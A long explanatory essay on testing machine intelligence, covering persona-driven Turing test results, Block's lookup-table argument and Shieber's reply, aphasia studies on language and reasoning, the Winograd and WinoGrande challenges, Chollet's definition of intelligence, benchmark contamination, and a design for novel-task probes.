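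But comparing a machine with a real person doesn't help an interrogator who judges them on the wrong feature. If interrogators think slang is a sign of a human, a machine that uses slang will repeatedly beat a person who writes in full sentences. The Finnish judges made this mistake. In 23 of their 178 question-by-question assessments, they explicitly cited colloquial language, always as a sign of the human. They were right in 2 of those cases, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, but the judge chose the other as the human's because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb.

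The same mistake appears when all judgements based on language are counted together. They scored −0.35 on the identification ratio, so the judges would have done better to reverse them. Judgements based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14, and those based on the known abilities and habits of language models scored 0.29. Segersven and Henttonen note that in earlier games, where people imitated members of other social groups, language had consistently been the best clue. Judges who relied on it here were misled because a language model, unlike a human outsider, usually gets the local way of talking right.

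A superficial trick can therefore account for much of a machine's advantage over real people, provided that the machine can also carry on a conversation. ELIZA's rudeness won it some games, but it couldn't follow what the interrogator was saying, and it lost most of them. LLaMa and GPT-4.5 had to give sensible answers to whatever small talk came up, and the persona then tipped the comparison in their favour. A win rate can't show how much general competence such answers require.

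### Stricter tests and better judges

Some earlier three-player tests had very different results. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, failed a test with no time limit. Jones and Bergen cite two studies of older language models in which interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

Extra time may not explain why GPT-4-Turbo did badly, since GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed with 15 minutes. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, but prompts matter too. GPT-4.5 won only half as often with the short prompt as with the persona, and GPT-4o, though newer than GPT-4-Turbo, also did badly without a persona. A strict procedure can make a test fairer to the interrogator, but it doesn't show what a machine could do with a better prompt.

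Better-motivated interrogators might do better, and Jones and Bergen suggest offering rewards. A little evidence on this comes from *Who are you?*, in which groups of three friends played a game where one impersonated another and the third had to say who was who. Interrogators knew both players and earned $5 for a correct verdict, but they were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is no better than chance at that sample size. Those who were wrong were still 72% confident on average. However, the rules kept them to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and barred personal questions that would have settled the matter at once.

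In a separate part of the same study, 20 friends and colleagues of one of the researchers each chatted with him and with a system built from ten years of his messages. Thirteen correctly picked the researcher. Twenty rounds are too few to show whether they could tell the two apart. The system also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that was already old by 2026.

Expertise might help more than money, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models, and people who had played more games, were better at spotting the AI. The 2026 experiments found no consistent effect of either knowledge or regular chatbot use. But those participants rated their own knowledge, and someone who has read about language models may never have practised spotting one. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, and letting interrogators practise with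 feedback. Their own participants never found out whether their verdicts were right, so an interrogator who trusted slang in the first round had no reason to stop trusting it in later rounds.

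## Could a system converse well without general competence?

In principle, a machine could hold a good conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote in 1956 that a machine with a set response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without fitting anyone's ordinary idea of it (quoted in Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) develops this idea in detail.

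Block starts with every exchange that people could type in an hour, which is a finite number because a typist can press only so many keys. A large team of programmers picks out and records the exchanges in which one party always makes sense. To keep the personality consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded exchanges that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the exchanges that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. In a tidier version, the programmers store a branching tree with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point.

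This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". A programmer thought of any clever pun it makes. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The games are brilliant, but a spectator learns nothing from them about how well the person copying the moves can play.

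Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A single counterexample refutes a definition, even if nobody could build the system it describes, so he concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He didn't require the system to work as people do, since Martians whose minds worked quite differently could still be intelligent.

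McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that Block's verdict, which most readers accept, depends on who filled in the table. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. Software could convert the model into a table without anyone composing the replies. The table would have to store a delay for each character, since the person being modelled would take longer to divide than to add. McDermott sees this table as an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who thought the original intelligent would have no good reason to dismiss the table. This is a fair objection to Block's proof, but it matters less for testing general competence, because on either account something competent had to produce the replies first.

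### Why nobody could build the table

Block knew his machine was impractical. He cited an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's test, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible exchanges. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible for his argument to work. Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts this as a point about definitions but thinks a test in the actual universe can still rule out such a machine.

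A smaller example shows how fast the table grows. Suppose an interrogator has ten sensible ways to continue after each word. There are then 10ⁿ possible conversations in which the interrogator says *n* words. The machine's words don't add to this count, because it needs only one stored reply to each thing the interrogator might say. At 100 words there are 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so that is about 10²⁰ conversations for every atom.

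An interrogator hears only a few of these conversations, though, and a machine might have stored good replies to just those. Shieber deals with this by sampling. Suppose the interrogator draws *k* test conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine makes sense in more than three-quarters of them. If it could really manage fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of such a good result would be less than

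e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that does this well almost certainly has a general capacity to reply sensibly, which Shieber defines for the example as making sense in at least half of all possible conversations. He doesn't require perfection, because people sometimes talk nonsense too.

Storing replies to the conversations in the sample would take little space, but the space needed to store replies to half of all possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber sets a deliberately generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits on the information the universe can hold. English carries about five bits per word, so a table of that size could cover conversations of only about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Tighter estimates from physics allow about 10¹²⁰ bits, which shortens the time further. A machine that keeps passing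 longer tests must therefore compress, working out its replies from something far smaller than a list of them.

Shieber compares this to an interactive proof, a computer science method for testing a claim by asking random questions that a bluffer would eventually get wrong. The result is not a deductive proof, because it allows a tiny chance of error and assumes a limit on storage. Block's machine remains logically possible, although no examiner will ever encounter one.

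The same calculation can be done for a language model, using the model's size instead of the universe's. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed the three-player Turing test, consists of about 405 billion stored numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A lookup table that size could cover only conversations of up to about nine words, so the model isn't looking up whole conversations.

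### What compression leaves open

Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. His calculation also applies only if the interrogator samples from all possible conversations, but interrogators in the three-player experiments mostly made small talk. If they sent each witness about four messages averaging ten words, ten options for each word would give 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of messages. No existing computer could store a reply for each, but the number is far below the physical limits that Shieber relies on.

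He also describes a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and sends each interrogator's messages to the other. Each interrogator is then talking to an intelligent person, but the program has no ability of its own. An examiner can prevent this trick by isolating the machine. Still, the program is very short, so small size does not guarantee competence.

To compress its replies, a system has to learn different things for different subjects. A table of sums of two numbers with up to five digits needs about ten billion entries. The obvious way to get them all right in less space is to use a procedure for addition, and a system with that procedure can add. Small talk has looser patterns. A sympathetic question is a reasonable response to almost any complaint, and "no idea, sorry" will do for almost any hard question. ELIZA could respond to endlessly many sentences with what Block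 describes as 200 lines of code. Its responses were poor, but a system with a far larger set of patterns in how people talk might respond well and still have no method for solving a problem that nobody had discussed.

Block himself suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as most people could succeed by combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, because people get bored, misread questions and ramble. So Shieber's reply rules out pure memorisation, but not a system that has learned how people talk without learning how to solve problems.

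### Reasoning without language

Whether a system can converse well without general competence is an empirical question. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting the language itself right, including its grammar and idioms. For example, a writer uses it to choose "are" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", although the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence means using language to do things in the world. It includes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and understanding other people.

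They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Severe aphasia, a language impairment usually caused by a stroke, provides a stronger test because it shows what people can still do when much of that network is damaged.

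The newest study of this kind is *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, in which Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two people with aphasia so profound that neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one task, the participants saw a list of numbers before and after a hidden rule had changed it, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to find the rule by testing guesses on new lists. One solved 19 of 25 puzzles and the other 39 of 40, in line with people without aphasia. On a standard test of reasoning with patterns of shapes, both scored roughly two standard deviations above the average for their age.

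These number puzzles are much like new-task probes, yet both people would have failed a Turing test within a message or two.

Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults. The language network responded more strongly to sentences than to nonsense words, and this difference was more than four times as large as the difference between its responses to discovering a rule and applying a known one. Hard deductions produced no more activity there than easy ones.

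Some evidence suggests that losing language does impair reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who didn't. Those with aphasia averaged 35% on a task that involved arranging pictures to tell a story, while the others averaged 61%, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the injury. The groups were about equally good at matching faces, so poor eyesight or attention is an unlikely explanation. But injuries of the same size can be in different places, and Kean and colleagues point out that the language areas lie close to areas used for other thinking, so a stroke could damage both. Even two people who reason normally with almost no language are strong evidence that adults don't need language for that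 kind of reasoning, however the average patient performs.

People may still need language to learn to reason. Baldo and colleagues also describe Chelsea, a deaf woman who had no exposure to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual tasks but poorly on tests of reasoning. The two people whom Kean and colleagues tested had both used language into their forties. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult brain don't show that language and thought developed separately.

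### Language without reasoning

Aphasia shows that people can think with very little language. Critics of the Turing test need evidence of the reverse, that someone can speak fluently without general competence, and the human cases of this are weaker. Mahowald and colleagues mention semantic dementia, a degenerative disease in which people can still speak but lose knowledge such as what colour pumpkins usually are, even when tested with pictures. According to *From thought to language*, speech in Wernicke's aphasia remains fluent and fairly grammatical but often has little meaningful content. An interrogator would probably notice either condition before long.

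Mahowald and colleagues say that an average conversation requires all four of the functional skills they list. Formal competence is therefore only part of conversational fluency, and a system with nothing but grammar and idiom would soon stop making sense. Their distinction between formal and functional competence helps the critics only if a system can converse using a simpler substitute for the functional skills, such as repeating what people usually say about a subject, and if that substitute fails on anything new.

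Early language models were fairly good examples of systems that converse well without general competence. Mahowald and colleagues cite a model trained on about as much language as a child might hear. It picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. GPT-3, released in 2020, was far larger and wrote fluently, but it was much better at adding two-digit numbers than three-digit ones. Some models recognised the form of a sentence like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax was better, the semantics was better too.

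Models showed a similar pattern in social reasoning. Some seemed to have mastered stories in which one character moves an object while another is away, and the reader has to say where the absent character will look for it. When researchers changed the story so that someone told the absent character about the move, the models' scores fell below chance, apparently because they had learned how such stories usually go.

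These failures are out of date, but they show that a system's fluency can far exceed its reasoning ability. Mahowald and colleagues found that grammar emerged from training to predict text and improved dramatically with more such training, whereas functional skills improved less consistently. Developers turned to extra training and outside tools such as calculators to improve those skills. GPT-4 is perhaps the best example of this gap, since interrogators accepted it as human in about half of the earlier two-player games, yet it was unreliable at arithmetic with large numbers. The example is weakened, though, because most people are also unreliable at such arithmetic without a pencil.

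### Does predicting text require understanding its subject?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same training method, arguing that a program can't predict human text well without modelling what the text is about. Mahowald and colleagues accept a cautious version of this argument. They say text contains so much information about the world that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence.

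The sum from Turing's paper shows how this could work. Suppose that a web page contains "34957 + 70764 =" followed by the answer. A program that only knows what sums look like will expect some digit or other, and might give each a probability of 1/10. One that can add will give the right digit a probability close to 1. Training normally uses a penalty of

−log₂ p

where *p* is the probability that the program gave to whatever actually came next. The first program's penalty is about 3.3 bits per digit and the second's is close to zero. Because training adjusts a model to reduce the penalty, it favours a model that can add. In the same way, it favours one that can follow a chess game or work out who committed the murder in a detective story.

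The argument depends on how well the program must predict. If one character in a million were a digit in such a sum (an invented figure), learning to add would reduce the average penalty by only about 0.000003 bits per character. Grammar and common phrases affect almost every sentence, so a program can become a good predictor, and a fluent writer, long before it can add. It also has to predict what people wrote even when they were wrong, as in the answer Turing's witness gave. The argument is strong for a perfect predictor and for subjects that people write about constantly. It is weakest for problems unlike anything in the training text, which matter most in a test of general intelligence.

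Studying today's models can't show whether prediction alone would be enough, because developers no longer rely on it alone. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, attribute the marked recent improvement in reasoning to intensive training after the prediction stage. In their own experiments, they looked inside five models for the kind of separation researchers have found in the brain.

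The researchers chose five formal and five functional tasks, and for each they searched for a "circuit", the smallest part of the model's network that can do the task by itself. In a grammar task, for instance, the model might have to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. To test a circuit, the researchers replace all the signals outside it with signals recorded while the model read "The key on the cabinet". If the model still produces a plural verb, the circuit is enough for the task.

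The circuits for formal tasks had little in common with those for functional tasks. But the formal circuits also had little in common with one another, so the models had no single language network like the one in the brain. There were clearer signs of a division when Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to do another. Formal circuits worked better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits worked better on other functional tasks. Fluency and reasoning may therefore depend on partly different mechanisms in these models. That makes it more plausible that a model could have one without the other, but it is no evidence that any particular model does, since the human brain also handles them separately and most people can do both.

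## How do you build a task that a machine has not seen before?

A tester who wants to expose a fluent imitator needs a problem with no recorded answer, but nearly every problem resembles an older one. The less a solver can reuse from the older problem, the newer the task is. The tasks in the table start from a school problem ("Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?") and differ more from it with each row.

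| What is new | Example | What a solver can still reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | Anna has 4,317 apples and gives away 2,968. | The wording and the method |
| The story | A lighthouse keeper has 12 wicks and burns 5. | The method |
| A rule | Anna counts in base 9, so 12 − 5 is 6. | The idea of subtraction, but not the usual answer |
| The kind of task | The solver gets a game with no instructions and has to find out how to win. | General habits, such as trying something and noting what happens |

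Changing the numbers in a problem catches only a program that has memorised answers, and even a pocket calculator can handle new numbers. With a new story, the solver also has to recognise the old problem underneath. A new rule reveals more, because the usual method now gives a specific wrong answer (7 apples), so the tester can see when a solver has fallen back on habit. Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, describes researchers asking GPT-4 to add 27 and 62 in base 10 and then in base 9, where the answer is 100. GPT-4 did far better in base 10. For games, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, urge testers to change a familiar game's underlying structure rather than just adjust its settings.

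No task can be new in every respect, since the solver has to understand the question. People would also fail a completely unfamiliar task, so the tester would learn nothing from a machine's failure.

### The Winograd schema challenge

The first prominent replacement for the Turing test used new stories within a fixed kind of task. The computer scientist Hector Levesque published it in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The word "they" means the councilmen, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated".

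A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too big in one sentence and too small in the other. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what "it" refers to. In 2015, the researchers in Austin considered this kind of ambiguous-pronoun event.

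The proposal was a response to the weaknesses of conversation as a test. In the expanded 2012 version of *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complained that the Turing test requires a machine to pretend to be someone and that free conversation makes it easy to evade questions. A machine cannot use wordplay to evade a question with two possible answers, and anyone with the answer key can mark it.

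The pairing guards against crude tricks. A program that always picks the nearest noun will be right about one sentence in a pair and wrong about the other, so it will average 50%, the same as guessing. The designers also wanted the test to be "Google-proof", so that searching a large body of text wouldn't help. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so they rejected a pair in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast, and suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They noted that the protection would last only until someone posted the answers on the web.

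Sentences that met all these conditions were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three pairs an hour, and the standard collection has fewer than 300 sentences. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs solved 58% of 60 pronoun problems, while people solve about 90% of such problems. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the entrants had given their programs only the specific knowledge that the published examples required, and that those programs did no better than chance on new examples.

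Language models then solved the challenge within a few years. A common method was to write two versions of the sentence, one with "the trophy" in place of the pronoun and one with "the suitcase", and choose the version that the model rated more probable. Developers also gave models extra training on similar questions. The best score on 273 of the standard sentences rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% in November, close to the 92% that people had scored on about half of them. A researcher had predicted in 2011 that a clever graduate student could solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

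### Shortcuts in the Winograd sentences

Some of the sentences contained the kind of clue that the designers had tried to exclude. In one, a tree crashes through a roof during a storm and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a solver can choose the roof without considering the storm. In another, a man who has sold his house and bought a new one will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. Kocijan and colleagues found 481,000 Google results for moving out of "his old house" and two for moving out of "his new house".

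An earlier study had found such associations in 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%), but they explain very little of the models' success. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on similar questions. It scored 89.7% on the full collection and 89.5% without those 37 sentences.

Elazar and colleagues also looked for less obvious clues by cutting the sentences down to fragments that lacked the information needed to answer. Given only "because it is too large" and a choice between the trophy and the suitcase, a person could only guess. RoBERTa chose correctly on 65% of such fragments, so the wording or the choice of objects must have contained clues to the answers. But with only those clues, it scored about 25 points lower than it did on full sentences.

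Elazar and colleagues also proposed stricter marking, with a point only for getting both sentences of a pair right. RoBERTa's score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. The stricter marking alone accounts for nearly all of that fall, because two independent answers that are each right 89.7% of the time will both be right about 80% of the time (0.897² ≈ 0.805). A more telling result is that models with no extra training on such questions did no better than chance under the stricter marking. They concluded that much of the apparent common sense had come from the extra training. GPT-3 is a possible counterexample, because it scored 88.3% after seeing at most a few dozen examples, but its training text had included some of the test questions.

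### WinoGrande and the designers' verdict

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to repair the test in *WinoGrande* by making it much larger and removing the clues automatically. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences. People who write such pairs from scratch tend to repeat themselves, so each worker had to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. Other workers checked the results, and about 53,000 questions passed.

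The researchers then used a filter called AfLite to find questions that were too predictable. It works as follows.

1. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The filter trains 64 simple classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, to guess the answers from these numbers. It tests each classifier on the remaining questions.
3. If the classifiers are right about a question at least 75% of the time, the filter treats it as predictable. It deletes up to 500 of the most predictable questions.
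4. It repeats the process until it finds fewer than 500 to delete, or until too few questions remain.

In one pair of questions that AfLite flagged, a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other. A solver can work out what "them" refers to by matching the pleasant word to the object the monkey likes, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. A person reading one question at a time might not notice this pattern, but it is easy to detect across thousands of questions.

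About 12,000 questions remained after filtering. People scored 94%, and the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many practice questions they had, but a later system reached 91.2%. Kocijan and colleagues also found poor questions in the filtered set. In one, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because something was square, and the reader must choose between the tables and the tablecloths. By their count, 56% of the filtered questions had lost the partner question that protected against one-sided clues. Practice on WinoGrande questions also helped a model score 90.1% on the original Winograd sentences.

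*WinoWhat* (2025) reports that every model tested did worse when the researchers reworded WinoGrande questions. Questions that had appeared in the training data don't seem to explain the drop, so the models may have been relying on features of the original wording.

The verdict in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* carries particular weight because Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the test's original designers, helped write it. They concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had intended, but did not adequately test common sense. They had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun means, a machine would have to as well. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a 2011 email, predicting that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the challenge without any understanding.

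Kocijan and colleagues expressed their doubts about the common sense of language models in 2022, and models have improved greatly since. But Winograd scores couldn't have shown much of that improvement, because they were already close to the human level. For future tests, the researchers suggested questioning a system interactively or having it carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They accepted that such tests would be harder to mark, and wrote that if they had required explanations from the start, they would probably have ended up writing about the difficulty of grading them.

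### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Each Winograd sentence was new when its author wrote it, but developers had eight years to prepare for the format. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why this matters. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills separates it from skill itself, and depends on three quantities:

- priors, the relevant knowledge that a system has before it starts
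- experience, the relevant information it receives while learning
- generalisation difficulty, how far the task goes beyond what that information covers.

Leaving out the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks and levels of skill, intelligence is roughly

average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at chess. One started with the rules and played 50 games, and the other played 50 million. They have the same skill, but on this definition the first is far more intelligent. The formula's quantities are amounts of information, which Chollet defines by the length of the shortest program that would do a given job. No general method can calculate these lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

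The formula shows how a system can score highly without much intelligence if its developers increase the denominator. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC tests Chollet created, writes in *ARC-AGI Series* that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited prior knowledge or training data. If they know which task is coming, they can write the solution into the program or collect millions of practice examples. The score then shows how clever or well funded the developers are. The programs in the 2016 Winograd contest had not seen the test questions, but their developers had supplied the knowledge for the published ones. A test of the system's own ability to adapt therefore needs tasks that the system has not seen and its developers did not anticipate.

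Chollet calls the ability to handle new examples of a known task local generalisation. A spam filter needs it for each new email, as does a model trained on 40,000 Winograd sentences when it is given a new one. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations within a wide category, such as making coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before.

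This definition is difficult to apply to language models because nobody knows exactly how much relevant experience a large part of the web contains. Testers can at least measure the resources a system uses on each task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Accuracy scores alone don't show this difference, which is the one that matters most under Chollet's definition.

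*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this definition covers all of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more practical criticism that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. The Winograd challenge, which was built around pronouns, had much the same problem.

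### How new tasks leak

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is often hard to rule out because companies keep much of their training data secret. According to Ananya, OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of some well-known benchmarks. Testers therefore try to create held-out tasks, which they keep from the system and its developers until the test.

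The most direct way is to keep the test set private. The ARC tests, with their puzzles about coloured grids, show how this works. People write every task by hand, and each has its own logic. The tasks assume only knowledge that children usually have by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count small numbers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the three main sets of tasks in ARC-AGI-2:

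- The public training set has 400 tasks, which show solvers the format and what they need to know.
- The semi-private set has 120 unpublished tasks, which provide the running scores during a competition. Testers have also sent them to commercial models on companies' servers, so some may have leaked.
- The private set has another 120 tasks, which provide the final competition scores. In theory, no outsider has seen them.

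Having two hidden sets protects against a less obvious leak. A team that submits many versions of its program and keeps whichever scores best gradually fits the program to the hidden tasks, even if it never sees them. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. The running scores come from the semi-private set, so teams can't fit their programs to the private one this way. However, a commercial model that runs only on its owner's servers can't be tested on the private set without exposing the tasks to the owner.

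Even if a private task never leaks, it is less novel if it is too similar to the public ones. Chollet and colleagues think this has happened with the first two ARC tests. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, so ARC tasks must have been well represented in its training data. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the model's score.

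Testers can save effort by altering existing tasks. Rewording a question or changing its numbers keeps a machine from relying on a memorised answer, and testers can compare its results on the original and altered versions. But a developer can make the same kinds of changes to thousands of old questions and train a model on the results. A careless change can also make a question awkward or ambiguous, which would lower anyone's score.

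A computer program can generate far more questions than a person can write. A template with three two-digit numbers yields 729,000 questions, so a model is unlikely to have seen any particular one. However, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* warns, a single method may solve all of them, and a developer who obtains or imitates the generating program has unlimited practice material. Ying and colleagues want the generator to keep producing new rules and goals as well as new numbers, because even a new game soon becomes familiar. Language models can help invent such games, but a model that learned about games from the web may invent similar ones. Ying and colleagues also want people to play the games to check that they are learnable.

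Another option is to write the questions after the model's training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data, so that they can't have been in that data. But the author may unknowingly reuse an old idea, and a model that can search the web may find the published answers. Developers also update models, so the tester has to check which version is taking the test. The questions are new to the model only until the next round of training.

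A tester who improvises questions in the chat leaves the least time for them to leak and can follow up on a suspicious answer. But people are less original than they think, as WinoGrande found with its workers, and an invented riddle may resemble thousands already on the web. A tester may also keep asking until the model fails, then report only the failure. To compare two models fairly, the tester has to give both the same questions, which are no longer improvised by the second test. If the company trains on its users' chats, the questions may not be new to its next model.

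### A probe with a twin and a human baseline

Keeping a task new is only half the job, because a model can fail a new task for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty. A small example shows how to check for some of them. Suppose that a tester invents an operation ◇ and defines it as

a ◇ b = 2a + b

and then asks for (3 ◇ 4) ◇ 5. The part in brackets comes first, and 3 ◇ 4 is 2 × 3 + 4, or 10. Then 10 ◇ 5 is 2 × 10 + 5, which gives 25.

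With these numbers, different mistakes produce different answers. A solver who treats ◇ as ordinary addition gets 12. One who doubles the second number instead of the first gets 21, and one who works out 4 ◇ 5 first gets 19.

The tester also needs a familiar twin, a well-known task that matches the new one in form and difficulty. In this example, the twin is (3 + 4) + 5. A single answer could be wrong by chance, so the tester might write 100 new questions, each with a different operation, and a twin for each. A model and a group of people then answer both sets, and the people's scores are the human baseline. The scores below are invented.

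| | Familiar twins | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 98% | 60% | 38 points |
| People | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The model's excess drop is

(98 − 60) − (95 − 90) = 33 points

The twins rule out some simple explanations for the model's 60%. It got 98% of them right, so it can read brackets, add small numbers and give its answer in the required form. If it had scored 60% on the twins as well, the tester would have had no reason to attribute its errors to the new operation.

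The human baseline shows whether the new questions are simply harder or badly worded. If people had also dropped 38 points, from 95% to 57%, the excess would have been zero. The tester should then look for a fault in the questions before drawing conclusions about the model.

The questions involve more arithmetic than their twins, because ◇ requires two doublings that ordinary addition doesn't. The human scores account for this only if doubling is about as easy for the model as it is for people. A second control, 2 × (2 × 3 + 4) + 5, tests this directly because it is the same calculation in ordinary notation. If the model still scores about 98%, the arithmetic isn't the problem, and the model probably has trouble applying an unfamiliar definition.

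The margin of error on the 33 points also depends on the number of questions. If all the answers are independent, it is about 12 points either way with 100 questions of each kind. With only ten of each, it is about 39 points, so the whole excess could be due to luck.

Invented operations are also a familiar type of school exercise, so this probe uses a new rule within a known kind of task. The best models of 2026 would solve it easily. A tester can use the same design with a much stranger rule, but twins are harder to find for newer tasks. Addition is a fairly close twin for ◇, but an unexplained game has no well-known twin that requires the same exploration, so the tester has to rely mainly on the human baseline.

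## How do language models do on unfamiliar word problems?

A computer could solve school algebra word problems two years before Weizenbaum published ELIZA. Bobrow (1964), in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, described STUDENT, a program that accepted problems written in restricted English. It matched each sentence to a pattern and turned it into an equation. STUDENT would convert "The number of eggs Ben has is twice the number of eggs Anna has" and "The number of eggs Anna has is 6" (an invented example) into b = 2a and a = 6, and then solve for b. It could also use stored general information and make assumptions about ambiguous wording. But it treated all its input as algebra problems, so it didn't need any information about what eggs are.

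STUDENT could solve word problems with new numbers and characters as long as the sentences fitted its patterns. Nobody regards it as generally intelligent. Solving a word problem is therefore better evidence of general competence than conversation only if the problem is new in a way that the solver's methods don't already cover. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such problems for language models, mostly by altering familiar ones.

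### Fresh copies of old school problems

By 2024, the best language models could answer more than 95% of the questions in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The questions are public, so some of that success might have come from contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. In one, someone buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would give a profit of $24. (The answer is $44.)

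The researchers carefully matched the two sets. People wrote the new problems without help from a language model, and other people solved each one independently. The researchers rejected any problem on which the two answers differed, then discarded others so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. When reviewers saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people also solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 from the old set and 4.4 from the new one, so the new problems were no harder for people and perhaps slightly easier.

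Some models, notably those in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models with larger drops also tended to give a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K questions, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. Even these models could solve problems they hadn't memorised. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. The strongest models of the time did almost as well on the new problems as on GSM8K.

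*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that such a gap could also come from imperfect matching, for example if the new problems were harder in some way nobody had measured. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty, and such a difference would barely affect the score of a model that gets almost everything right. The link with memorised text still makes contamination the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

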